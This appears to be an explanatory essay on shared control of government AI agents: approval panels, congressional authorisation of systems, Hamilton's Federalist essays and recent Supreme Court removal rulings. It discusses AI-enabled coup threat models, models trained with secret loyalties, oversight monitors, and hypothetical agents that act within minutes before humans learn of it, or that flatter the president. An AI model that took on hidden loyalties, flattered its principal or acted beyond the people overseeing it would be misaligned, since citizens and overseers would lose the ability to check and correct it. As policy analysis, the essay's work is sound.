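# Executive Speed and Shared Control of Government AI

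## What would it mean for several people to control a government's AI?

Shared control of government AI is any arrangement under which no single official can direct a public body's AI systems alone. These systems are government AI agents, which take actions for the public body, such as querying records, issuing orders or operating networks, as well as answering questions. Each agent has a principal, the person or body whose instructions its makers built it to follow. If the principal is a single minister or general, that person commands the agent much as an officer would command a soldier who could not refuse orders.

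Proposals for shared control require other people to be involved when an official directs a government's AI to act. A colleague may have to co-sign, a committee of legislators may have to be told, or a legislature may have to pass a law first. Almost every such step adds friction, meaning anything that delays an action or can stop it, for governments with lawful aims as well as those that mean to abuse their power. Most of the proposals, and most of the relevant law, are American.

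### What government agents do in late 2026

The clearest public figures come from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its staff use commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil, which includes Agent Designer, a tool that lets people who cannot program build their own agents. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists mostly office tasks, such as writing after-action reports and memos and analyzing financial data. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and had run about 1.1 million sessions with them by mid-April. At roughly eleven sessions per agent, many were probably experiments that someone tried a few times and dropped.

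Some agents do save time. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference in November that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* also reports his account of a reporting agent for the White House's World Cup task force, which cut a 20-minute process to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the agents' builder. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that less than half of the department's employees were using AI at all, and that it was still unsettled whether the resulting work was good. Use has grown since then. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a senior official's count, which would be about two thirds of the 3 million people with access.

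More serious uses are harder to confirm. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites reports in its post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that Anthropic's model Claude played some part in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting against Iran. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after it had sought Claude for "all lawful uses" and the company had objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic defeated one such designation in a California court in August but lost 2–1 on another in the D.C. Circuit in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 18 November the government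 urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

No confirmed use involves an agent that commands forces or picks suspects without supervision, so the case for shared control rests largely on what agents may do in the future.

### The check that human staff provide

A leader who wants something unlawful done has so far needed other people to do it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a Lawfare research agenda by legal scholars, explains why those people sometimes refuse. American law protects federal employees from punishment at work for refusing to break the law. If they comply, prosecutors under a later president may charge them. They also bring their own moral and political commitments to the job. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, adds that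 soldiers and civil servants lack many of a president's legal protections, so they have more reason than a president to fear committing a crime.

Staff can also delay an order without openly refusing it, or expose it. The Lawfare scholars list the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that came to light because employees or officers spoke up. Some staff refuse outright, as several South Korean military commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. Forethought judges that their refusal probably prevented something worse.

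An AI agent does not fear prison or disgrace, so it has none of these motives unless somebody builds in a substitute. Its makers will also design it to keep government secrets. It may work so fast that it does the harm before a judge can order it to stop, leaving injured citizens to sue afterwards. O'Keefe also stresses scale, because one bad employee can do only so much damage, whereas one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The US Senate confirms the heads of departments but not the rest of the staff, because it could not vet everyone. He reasons that if a few systems come to do nearly all of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as the choice of its head.

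According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. A head of state whose military AI obeyed only him could do without their cooperation.

People who favour much the same remedies disagree about how likely such obedience is. The Lawfare scholars expect makers to optimise government agents for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. The Forethought researchers do not expect slavish loyalty by default, since they foresee pressure to make AI follow the law. They worry about rushed deployment in a crisis, and about designers who train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. If training can produce agents that reliably refuse unlawful orders, they would restore some of the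 lost check without requiring a second person's approval. O'Keefe, who has argued for "law-following AI", thinks it would not be enough, because every body of law has gaps that a clever system can exploit while staying legal.

There are reasons to be cautious about this argument. Human staff resist lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, and the Lawfare scholars acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on a president. Forethought also observes in its policy post that AI agents leave fuller records than people do of what they did and why, so an automated office could in principle be easier to audit than a human one.

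Shared control would also be an imperfect replacement for officials' ability to refuse orders. Thousands of people could refuse, and no leader had picked them for that purpose. A co-signature depends on a few named officials and takes effort every time, and it may offer little resistance if the leader can dismiss them. Officials are already becoming scarcer in some places for unrelated reasons. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a Pentagon official named Glassman told an audience in April that a resignation programme had cost the department "some really, really good people", at a time when staff were building tens of thousands of agents.

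### Forms of shared control, from weakest to strongest

The forms differ in who acts, at what moment, and what that person can stop.

| Form | Who acts | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Auditors, inspectors or courts that read the record | After the action | Nothing already done; they can expose it and press for an end to it |
| Notice to overseers | The legislators, judges or inspectors who receive it | Shortly before, during or after the action | Nothing directly; they can object, investigate or go to court |
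| Second signature | One further official | Before the action | The action, by refusing |
| k-of-n rule | Any k of n designated people | Before the action | The action, if fewer than k approve |
| Consent of another branch | A legislature or a court | Before the action, or before deployment of the system | The action or the whole system |

Forethought notes that contracts between AI companies and governments often require the company to retain no data, so an outside record may not exist unless the law demands one. Its policy post proposes requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and giving them the status of federal records. Someone would also have to read the logs, and agents produce so much material that the first reader would probably be another AI system that looks for suspicious behaviour.

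If that system sends its alarms directly to a court or a congressional committee, it gives overseers notice as well as keeping a log. The Lawfare scholars raise bolder versions as open questions, such as agents that update committees in real time or report abuses to Congress unprompted. An overseer who receives notice still cannot forbid an action, but may persuade a judge to forbid it if the notice comes early enough.

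Requiring a second signature gives someone other than the principal the power to block an action before it happens. This is called prior approval, as opposed to review afterward. Two signatures are the smallest case of multi-party authorization, a rule that an action goes ahead only if more than one person approves it. Each signatory is a veto point, a person whose refusal is enough to stop the action.

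A k-of-n rule loosens this. Suppose five officials hold approval rights and any three suffice. An official who wants to push an abusive order through needs three approvals, counting his own if he sits on the panel. An official who wants to block a legitimate order needs three refusals, because two would still leave three colleagues able to approve. In general:

- approval takes k people;
- blocking takes n − k + 1 people;
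- the two numbers always add up to n + 1.

On a panel of fixed size, requiring one more approval means that abuse takes one more person and obstruction takes one fewer. If everyone must approve, as with two signatures out of two, a single refusal blocks the decision. A larger panel can make both abuse and obstruction harder (three approvals out of five instead of two out of three, for example), but more people must then be reachable when a decision comes up.

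A cross-branch check is any power of the legislature or the courts to approve, stop or inspect what the executive does. Requiring another branch's consent is one such check, and its strength comes more from that branch's independence than from the number of people who must agree. Five co-signers who all owe their posts to the same president may all vote the same way, while a legislature or a court does not work for him. But a group can also misuse power. The Forethought researchers warn against training powerful AI systems to defer fully to a committee that interprets their rules, because the committee could then stage a coup itself.

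### Congressional approval of each system

O'Keefe's proposal is a strong form of shared control. He starts from the problem that building an AI system involves more design choices than Congress can foresee and write rules for through ordinary legislation. Judging a finished system is easier. Similarly, senators at a confirmation hearing weigh one nominee's record and character without first having to define good character in a statute.

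Congress would first name "Protected Use Cases", government functions in which abuse would be especially dangerous. Criminal investigation might be one. It would then ban the use of specified kinds of AI in those functions unless a statute allows it. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe models the ban on the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly permits it. The same law would approve some activities in advance, including testing and development, because agencies need to be able to build a system before they can propose using it.

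The executive would next develop a prototype, with generous funding from Congress, and brief the relevant committees as it went. When the system was ready, the president would submit a detailed proposal covering:

- the AI models inside the system, its technical safeguards and its test results;
- who may operate it, and for which purposes;
- which later modifications need no fresh approval.

Negotiation would follow, and Congress could amend the terms by adding reporting duties, an expiry date, or a clause that voids the approval if any safeguard is breached. Both houses would then vote on an ordinary bill, which would become law if the president signed it or Congress overrode his veto. The law would permit only that one deployment, and the ban would still apply to every other system in the protected functions.

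Legislators would need help to judge such submissions, so O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO). It would have majority staff, minority staff and some shared nonpartisan staff, with security clearances and secure computers for classified proposals. He does not want Congress to depend on assessments from the executive's own AI bodies, because they answer to the branch under review. The office would advise Congress, which would still hold the vote. O'Keefe treats congressional gridlock as perhaps the most compelling objection to the plan.

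### Several approvals for large forces

Forethought's report on coups proposes that no one person should control enough fully autonomous weapons to seize power. These are systems that could replace human soldiers. One way to do this is to keep today's chain of command. Junior officers would each control a small group of weapons, and a general could move a large force only through those officers, any of whom might refuse.

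The other route allows a large group of weapons to act as a single coordinated force and puts the check on its orders. After an official issues an order, several people must approve it before the weapons act. If the order would change the force's strategic objectives, the number of approvals required rises with the size of the change. A court might also have the power to veto an unlawful order. The researchers suggest a similar form of multi-party authorization for AI research, where projects that use more computing power could require more sign-offs.

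They call these recommendations preliminary, and the sketch doesn't specify who the approvers are, how many must agree, or how large a group counts as large. It does include a blunter tool for stopping a force, a remote off-switch under human control that does not rely on the AI's own judgement. Using the switch need not require the same number of people as starting a force.

The two proposals would cause delays at different stages. Under O'Keefe's, a government might wait months for a law authorizing a system, but an operator could then use it within the approved terms without asking anyone. Under Forethought's, each order to a large force would bring a new delay, possibly in the middle of a battle. A government could adopt both proposals. Neither would cover an agent that drafts memos for a logistics office.

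### What shared control might cost

Supporters of these checks accept that they have drawbacks. Forethought's policy post concedes that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it then loses to foreign rivals. The worry is old. Its classic American statement is Alexander Hamilton's argument for a single president with "energy", the capacity to decide and act with vigour, speed and, where needed, secrecy.

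Requiring prior approval takes time, and in an emergency the delay may decide the outcome. Each additional person who knows of a sensitive action could leak it. An overseer with the power to refuse can use it to obstruct a lawful policy or extract an unrelated concession. An overseer may also fail to answer, so the rules must specify whether silence counts as approval or refusal. Once several officials have signed off, each can blame the others for a mistake.

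## Why did Hamilton want one person in charge, and does his argument fit AI?

Alexander Hamilton published *Federalist* No. 70 in March 1788, as part of a newspaper series urging New Yorkers to ratify the proposed US constitution. Americans had recently thrown off a king's rule, and in most states the governor could do little without a council's consent. Some critics of the constitution wanted the president to have a council too. Hamilton opposed this, and his argument is relevant to shared control of AI because a panel that must approve an agent's actions closely resembles such a council.

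### Energy and safety in No. 70

In *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton argues that a weak executive carries out the laws badly, and that a government that does this is a bad government, whatever its merits in theory. He notes that the Roman republic often turned to the absolute power of a dictator when it was threatened by invaders or by plotters at home.

He then names four ingredients of energy:

- unity, meaning that one person holds the executive power;
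- duration, a term long enough to carry a policy through;
- adequate provision for support, chiefly pay that does not leave the officeholder at the legislature's mercy;
- competent powers, or enough legal authority to do the job.

Hamilton argues that an energetic executive must also be safe "in the republican sense", which requires dependence on the people and responsibility. By responsibility, he means that the public can blame officials and the law can punish them.

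Most of the essay concerns unity. Hamilton writes that one person shows more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group, and that these qualities shrink as the group grows. A constitution can destroy unity by giving the power to two or more equals, as Rome did with its consuls, or by naming a single chief who must obtain the agreement of a council. Hamilton concedes that his objections to the first arrangement apply less strongly to the second, but says they still carry considerable weight.

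Hamilton's reasons are largely psychological. Colleagues of equal rank, he argues, compete and come to dislike each other. People oppose a plan because they had no part in it or because someone they dislike proposed it, and once they have objected, they try to defeat it out of pride. In an emergency, these quarrels could block the government's most important measures. Even if no one on a council were plotting, ordinary differences of opinion would slow it down.

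Hamilton writes that in a legislature, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". Party quarrels there sometimes obstruct good laws, but they also make members think longer and restrain the majority, and they end once a measure is voted into law. In an executive, however, the people who lost the argument may help carry out the plan, and they can hamper it from start to finish.

This distinction separates two proposals for controlling government AI. O'Keefe would have Congress debate a system before anyone uses it, and Hamilton expected delay to do some good in that kind of debate. Forethought's idea of requiring several approvals for each order to a large autonomous force would bring debate into the conduct of a war, where Hamilton most feared divided command.

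Hamilton also has an objection unrelated to speed, which is that plurality "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". A governor can say that his council overruled him, the councillors can say that they were divided, and outsiders cannot tell who is lying. Public opinion then restrains officials less, because blame is spread over several people, and citizens lose the chance to find out whom to remove or prosecute. Hamilton thought England's king needed a council because the law did not hold the king accountable, and somebody had to answer for the advice he received. A president answers for his own conduct, so a council would only help him avoid blame.

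Hamilton also denies that a small group is safer than one person. Its members can unite under an artful leader and have more influence together than any of them would alone, while a single ruler attracts more suspicion. He cites the decemvirs, ten Roman magistrates who usurped power. Supporters of a presidential council had suggested six to twelve members, and he thinks even twelve could easily conspire. A panel of five with approval rights over an AI agent would be smaller than any of these groups.

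### Checks that Hamilton accepted

In *The Federalist 77*, from April 1788, Hamilton described a council he knew well, in which New York's governor and a few others met in private to make appointments. Hamilton wrote that the governor could too often control two of the other four members, which gave him three votes out of five. He could also schedule meetings when members who resisted him would find it hard to attend. The public never learned who had proposed a bad appointment or who had opposed it. A three-of-five rule for an AI agent would be open to both tricks unless its designers fixed who chooses the members and how they vote when absent.

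Hamilton preferred the arrangement in the federal Constitution, under which the president nominates senior officers and the Senate consents. They share the decision, but each has a separate public role, so the president takes the blame for a bad nomination and the Senate for rejecting a good one. Hamilton answered the complaint that senators would restrain the president by saying that "this is precisely what must have been intended".

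Hamilton closed his essays on the presidency by asking whether the office was safe as well as energetic. His answer relied on elections every four years, impeachment and criminal prosecution. He added that the Constitution placed the president under the control of a branch of the legislature in the only cases where abuse was "materially to be feared". So he accepted prior approval by another branch for some dangerous powers, but opposed a small body inside the executive that hid who had done what.

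### The dispute over dismissals

Hamilton also wrote in No. 77 that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint" officers. He valued this because it would discourage a new president from removing capable ones. His statement has troubled later admirers of a strong presidency because it is hard to reconcile with the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power, usually by being able to dismiss them.

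National Review's *The Perennial Publius, part 77* treats the line as a plain mistake about the Constitution. The legal scholar Tillman (2010) proposes that "displace" meant "replace", so that Hamilton was saying only that the Senate must approve a successor and left open who could dismiss an officer. The political scientist Bailey (2010) argues in *The Traditional View of Hamilton's Federalist No. 77 and an Unexpected Challenge* that Hamilton meant what he wrote, because he wanted steady and expert administration. Bailey found that Hamilton wrote in 1775 of judges and officers whom a prince "can displace and change as often as he pleases", where "replace" makes poor sense. He admits that this does not settle the question and that most scholars share neither his view nor Tillman's.

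Hamilton may also have changed his mind. William Loughton Smith, a congressman, had used No. 77 in debate to argue against presidential dismissals. In a June 1789 letter, he reported that Publius, the pen name used for the essays, had sent word of a change of view. Historians disagree about how much the letter proves. Bailey replies that if Hamilton did change his mind, this would only confirm that his original idea of energy did not include the president dismissing officers alone.

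Unitarians and their critics disagree about what the debate in which Smith spoke settled. The First Congress was setting up the first departments and had to decide who could dismiss their heads. Unitarians hold that James Madison persuaded it that the Constitution gives this power to the president. Just Security's *Lost to History* (2026), by two writers who had filed briefs on the subject, disputes this. It cites the legal historian Jed Shugerman's finding that Madison's view never had a majority in the House. It adds that members were deciding only whether the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, and never considered whether Congress could protect an officer from dismissal without cause.

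In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority gives the unitarian reply, quoting No. 70 to support a president's power to fire federal trade commissioners at will. Chief Justice John Roberts also relies on No. 72, excerpted in *Federalist 68, 70, 72*, where Hamilton calls the people who manage executive business "assistants or deputies" of the president, subject to his "superintendence". Roberts reasons that deputies who could use the president's power against his wishes would become the controlling council that Hamilton feared. Madison called the proper arrangement a "chain of dependence", in which officers depend on the president and the president on the community. City Journal's *Trump v Slaughter* concludes that voters who dislike an agency's work should be able to blame and replace the president.

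Unitarians have a good argument from the hierarchy in No. 72, but Hamilton never says there that superintendence requires the power to dismiss at will. A few lines later he warns of "ruinous mutability" if each new president replaces the people in subordinate posts. Both camps accept that Hamilton rejected a council with a veto over the president and assumed that the deputies who carried out the president's wishes would be people, and this point is more useful for AI.

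### A model of the president in every office

Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that practical limits have constrained presidents more than the law has. One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees, whatever courts say about his power to fire them. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the Army, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this obstacle within a few years, making unitary control workable for the first time.

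Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check memos and recommendations against his priorities. The model could also generate a presidential opinion on matters he had never considered, such as guidance on organic food labels. Rozenshtein estimates that even a studious president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues, which leaves the rest to officials. To keep the model accurate, staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and feed his corrections back into it.

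Rozenshtein defended the idea in a December 2025 conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He said officials might have to clear each policy decision with the model, which would act as a kind of oracle. The model could also decide individual cases about benefits, immigration or import fees, which he guessed make up 99 percent of the executive's decisions by volume. If a system scored asylum applications, the White House could then tune it to reject or accept almost everyone.

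Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn preferences that keep shifting. He cited the US boat strikes near Venezuela, where a commander ordered a second strike on a boat in September. President Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Rozenshtein, judging from what he knew of Trump, said the president would "absolutely" have taken the second strike, though he added that Trump also likes to avoid bad publicity. A model trained on the same public record might well have made the same guess. Nobody could then say for certain whether the model had wrongly predicted what Trump wanted or Trump had changed his mind after the strike drew criticism.

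Rozenshtein answered that the proxy only has to represent the president better than the present chain of human subordinates. It would matter most on obscure questions that no political appointee is following, and even a 10 percent increase in the president's power would be a big change. Goldsmith found this modest version much easier to defend. He also thought the government wasn't competent enough to build the full version within three to five years, and Rozenshtein largely agreed. The nearest real example is a limited one from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which reportedly set up Meta's Llama 2 model to process employees' replies to mass emails. Rozenshtein did not know how far that effort got.

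DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, accepts in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that AI may concentrate presidential power. Rozenshtein's model would push the president's views down through the bureaucracy, but DiNapoli thinks the greater change will come from pushing information up to a single model in the Oval Office. The president would use one interface connected to separate agents for each department or for tasks such as briefings and legal analysis, and these agents would draw on classified and unclassified data. In DiNapoli's example, John F. Kennedy could have consulted such a system during the Cuban missile crisis after hearing his human advisers.

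Few existing rules would bind it. Most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli thinks the president need not obey. Constitutional privacy protections and presidential records law would still apply. He warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government. He also asks whether a president who simply follows the model's advice has abdicated. Justice Department lawyers have long held that a president cannot delegate certain acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill.

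### How Hamilton's premises fare

AI strengthens Hamilton's case for speed in one respect. He blamed delay on rivalry and wounded pride, and copies of one model would not compete for rank or oppose a plan because a colleague had drafted it. Human co-signers would look slow beside them. But AI also saves the executive enough time to wait for a signature. If an agent cuts a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, as the head of the Pentagon's AI task force claimed, an hour's wait gives up only one of the 85 hours saved.

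At the other extreme, speed can separate action from the person meant to command it. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that detects a foreign probe of the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disrupts the attacker's networks within three minutes, using authority that officials delegated in advance. An officer hears of the operation at 3:51, and the president hears of it at breakfast. Hamilton wanted dispatch together with a single decision-maker, and such a system provides only the dispatch.

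Hamilton's argument about blame only partly fits a proxy model. Defenders could say that a president who installs a model of himself in every agency is clearly answerable for all its results, with no civil servants left to accuse of sabotage. That seems right for broad patterns. If the system rejects nearly every asylum claim, voters know whose policy it is. The argument is less convincing when the model gets a single claim wrong on a question the president had never considered. The president can say that the system misread him, and the official who passed on the result can say that the system required it.

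*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes how this could happen by comparing AI to the rules and precedents that civil servants already cite to justify what they do. Like them, AI can shape an official's decision but cannot bear responsibility for it. "The model advised it" could become a new version of the excuse that the council had overruled the governor. DiNapoli's adviser could be abused in the same way, although the president at least sees the question and makes the choice. Hamilton could defend a royal council because its members answered to the nation for their advice, which no model can do.

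Hamilton also believed a lone executive would be easy to watch. The public can follow what a president says and signs, but it cannot see what an AI model has learned. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that someone could train a model to advance a particular person's interests whenever a chance arose. The only agencies that can look for such loyalties belong to the executive branch, which might have planted them. If the president's staff control every inspection, the public cannot see most of the "single object" Hamilton wanted it to watch.

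A proxy would also remove the human deputies. When President Nixon's White House drew up a list of his enemies, the leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service refused to base tax audits on it. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) stresses that the president could have dismissed these officials at any time. They refused because they believed they had their own duty to execute the law faithfully. So even officials whom the president could fire at will acted as a check on him. A model built to predict his wishes would act as a check only if its designers had trained it to refuse.

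AI proxies would also make government less stable. Hamilton feared the disorder that follows when a new president replaces his subordinates, which takes months. The White House could retrain or swap a proxy on inauguration day and reverse policy in thousands of offices at once. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) identifies a related danger in the rules that governments write to keep AI accountable. A successor inherits these rules along with the AI systems and may undermine the rules openly or covertly. Procedures that made an administration easy to inspect may also make it easier to manipulate.

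On balance, Hamilton's argument supports a president who decides important matters in person and takes the blame, with help from deputies who can be questioned. It does not support Rozenshtein's oracle. DiNapoli's model fits it better, provided the president still exercises judgement. The argument is also a serious objection to small approval panels that meet in private, whether or not they are approving AI actions.

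### Democratic control and bureaucratic friction

The best argument for using AI to carry out a president's wishes across the bureaucracy is that voters chose the president but not the bureaucracy. Goldsmith pressed this point when Rozenshtein compared the result to dictatorship. Presidents as different as Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt tried to bring officials into line, and if the AI system obeys the law, carrying out an elected leader's instructions looks democratic. At present, those instructions pass through many layers of people who may misunderstand them or quietly stall. A model that applied one policy everywhere would also treat similar cases alike, so an applicant's result would depend less on which official handled the file.

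*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that if developers could reliably align a government system with a statute's objectives, overseers would need fewer procedural checks on its motives and could focus on whether it was achieving those objectives. Agencies could then act faster. But this assumes that the system serves the purposes Congress enacted. A model of the president's preferences serves the president's purposes instead, and these will conflict with Congress's whenever a president dislikes a law he has to execute.

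Elections also give voters less precise control than the argument implies. Voters choose once every four years between candidates with long lists of policies. They cannot have approved opinions on wetlands permits or rural broadband that a model inferred later. Rozenshtein suggests that a balance among the president, Congress and the civil service may express the public's will better than one official's preferences.

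People who value bureaucratic friction think it protects citizens from power that elections can't check in time. The clearest example is the refusal to audit Nixon's enemies, who needed protection long before the next vote. Friction also moderates harsh laws. Rozenshtein observes that Congress set many penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would pursue serious cases and leave trivial ones alone. A system that punished every violation could apply each statute exactly as written and still be far more severe than legislators intended.

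Bureaucratic friction protects bad policies and lazy offices as readily as it protects citizens. An official who loses a file on purpose answers to nobody, a problem Hamilton would have recognised. Open refusal on legal grounds is easier to defend than quiet delay, because courts, inspectors and others can see who refused and judge the reasons.

The case for independence is strongest where officials decide the rights of particular people. Bremer and Eskridge (2026) argue in *The Unitary Executive and the Due Process State* that presidential control must coexist with impartial officers, because a president needs them to faithfully execute the laws that call for adjudication. An asylum officer who had to clear each ruling with an AI model of the president's wishes would hardly be impartial.

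Rosenblum and Hills (2026), in *Presidential Administration After Arthrex*, look for a principled way to distinguish when a president may control officials to pursue policy goals from when the law may limit him to supervising good administration. Under such a distinction, a president's AI model could help draft rules or set enforcement priorities, but it would have no part in deciding whether to audit a particular taxpayer or deport a particular family.

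## Which checks on executive AI does the US Constitution allow?

The US Constitution has no rule about who must approve the actions of a government's AI. If Congress made one, a court would have to judge it by cases about human officials. Some of those cases concern laws that protect officials from dismissal by the president, and others concern laws that give Congress a part in carrying out its own statutes. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about protected officials, and it left most of these officials open to dismissal.

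### The end of protected commissioners

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Congress gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit known as for-cause protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these faults. He told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because the Supreme Court had upheld the FTC's for-cause protection in 1935.

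*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) arose after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Herbert Hoover had appointed. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had struck down a law that required the president to get the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster, and had described his power to fire executive officers broadly. But in *Humphrey's Executor* the justices unanimously allowed for-cause protection for FTC commissioners, reasoning that the agency's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and so used no executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with the same structure. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court also allowed for-cause protection for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials, but it stopped relying on the "quasi" labels and conceded that the FTC's powers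 were at least partly executive.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president. Chief Justice Roberts's argument starts from the opening words of Article II, which vest "the executive Power" in a single president. One person cannot execute every law, so the president needs officers, and the power they use is his. Because he answers to the voters for how they use it, he must be able to dismiss officers he no longer trusts.

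Besides Hamilton's warning in No. 70 about a controlling council, Roberts cited Charles Pinckney's remark at the Constitutional Convention that an able council would thwart the president and a weak one would give him cover. Both passages are about people whose agreement the president needs, so a future administration could quote the passages against a panel of AI approvers even if it could fire every member. The ruling itself, however, covers only dismissal.

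The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and Roberts called all three activities executive. In general, he wrote, an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a "congressional mandate against private parties". The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the idea that Congress may shield an agency that has no executive power.

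Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that Congress and the president had worked out such questions between themselves since the founding. She accepted that officials should answer to the president, but thought Congress could weigh that accountability against continuity and impartiality. She also pointed out that a limit on how many seats one party may hold does little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. The FTC, for example, was down to two commissioners, both Republicans.

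The decision leaves several questions open. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power, because the FTC's work fell well within the "heartland" of that power. He also left undecided the status of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The majority did not say what happens to inferior officers, who work under a more senior official. An 1886 precedent lets Congress protect some of them, but at oral argument the government did not deny that its reasoning would apply to them too.

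### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a different Supreme Court majority left in force an order that keeps Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025, citing claims that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had fired a governor in the central bank's 111 years. The five justices in the majority held that a governor has a right to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, which Trump had not given Cook. The lower courts must still decide whether he had good cause.

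Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, also found the protection constitutional. The first Congress had chartered a national bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The president could appoint and dismiss only five of the 25 directors of its successor. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping politics out of monetary policy.

The government had not contested the point. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports Justice Barrett's objection that the question lay outside the case and that the answer was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The law professor Peter Shane is harsher in The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris*, where he interprets the law as now giving the president control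 of all executive power unless Congress intruded on it early enough to satisfy the justices. A critique in Just Security faults Roberts for giving only one sentence of *Slaughter* to the link between the old banks and the Federal Reserve.

*Cook* suggests how a protected AI board might survive a constitutional challenge. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Court might look for founding-era bodies that resemble the office in dispute. For a panel of approvers, the best precedent is probably the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress set up in 1790 to buy back government debt. Its members were the vice president, the chief justice and three cabinet officers, and any three of the five could act with the president's approval.

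Sotomayor cited the commission as an early body with some independence, because no president can fire a chief justice or a vice president. Roberts answered that the president could still have removed either of them from the commission, though Sotomayor found no evidence that this ever happened. Neither suggested that requiring several approvals was unlawful. The example therefore supports joint approval more strongly than it supports approvers the president cannot dismiss.

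### Limits on what Congress can do itself

Congress often wants a say in particular decisions without passing a law each time. For half a century it used the legislative veto, a clause that let one or both houses, or a committee, cancel an executive act. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, and the House voted to cancel the suspension, as the statute allowed. The Supreme Court held that the vote was legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights, and that legislation must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. Congress had adopted nearly 300 such clauses, including one that let it end a declared emergency without the president's approval.

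In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court reviewed a deficit-reduction law that had the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, work out spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress could remove the Comptroller General on certain grounds by joint resolution. The Court held that Congress may not entrust the execution of a law to an officer it can remove, and that deciding what the budget law required was execution. After these two cases, Congress may still authorise, forbid and investigate, but it may not decide case by case what an official does.

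### When a president ignores a statute

The usual guide to whether a president may disregard a law is Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized steel mills during the Korean War to head off a strike, and the Court ruled that he lacked the power. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
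- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the action falls in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on circumstances.
- If Congress has forbidden it, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict.

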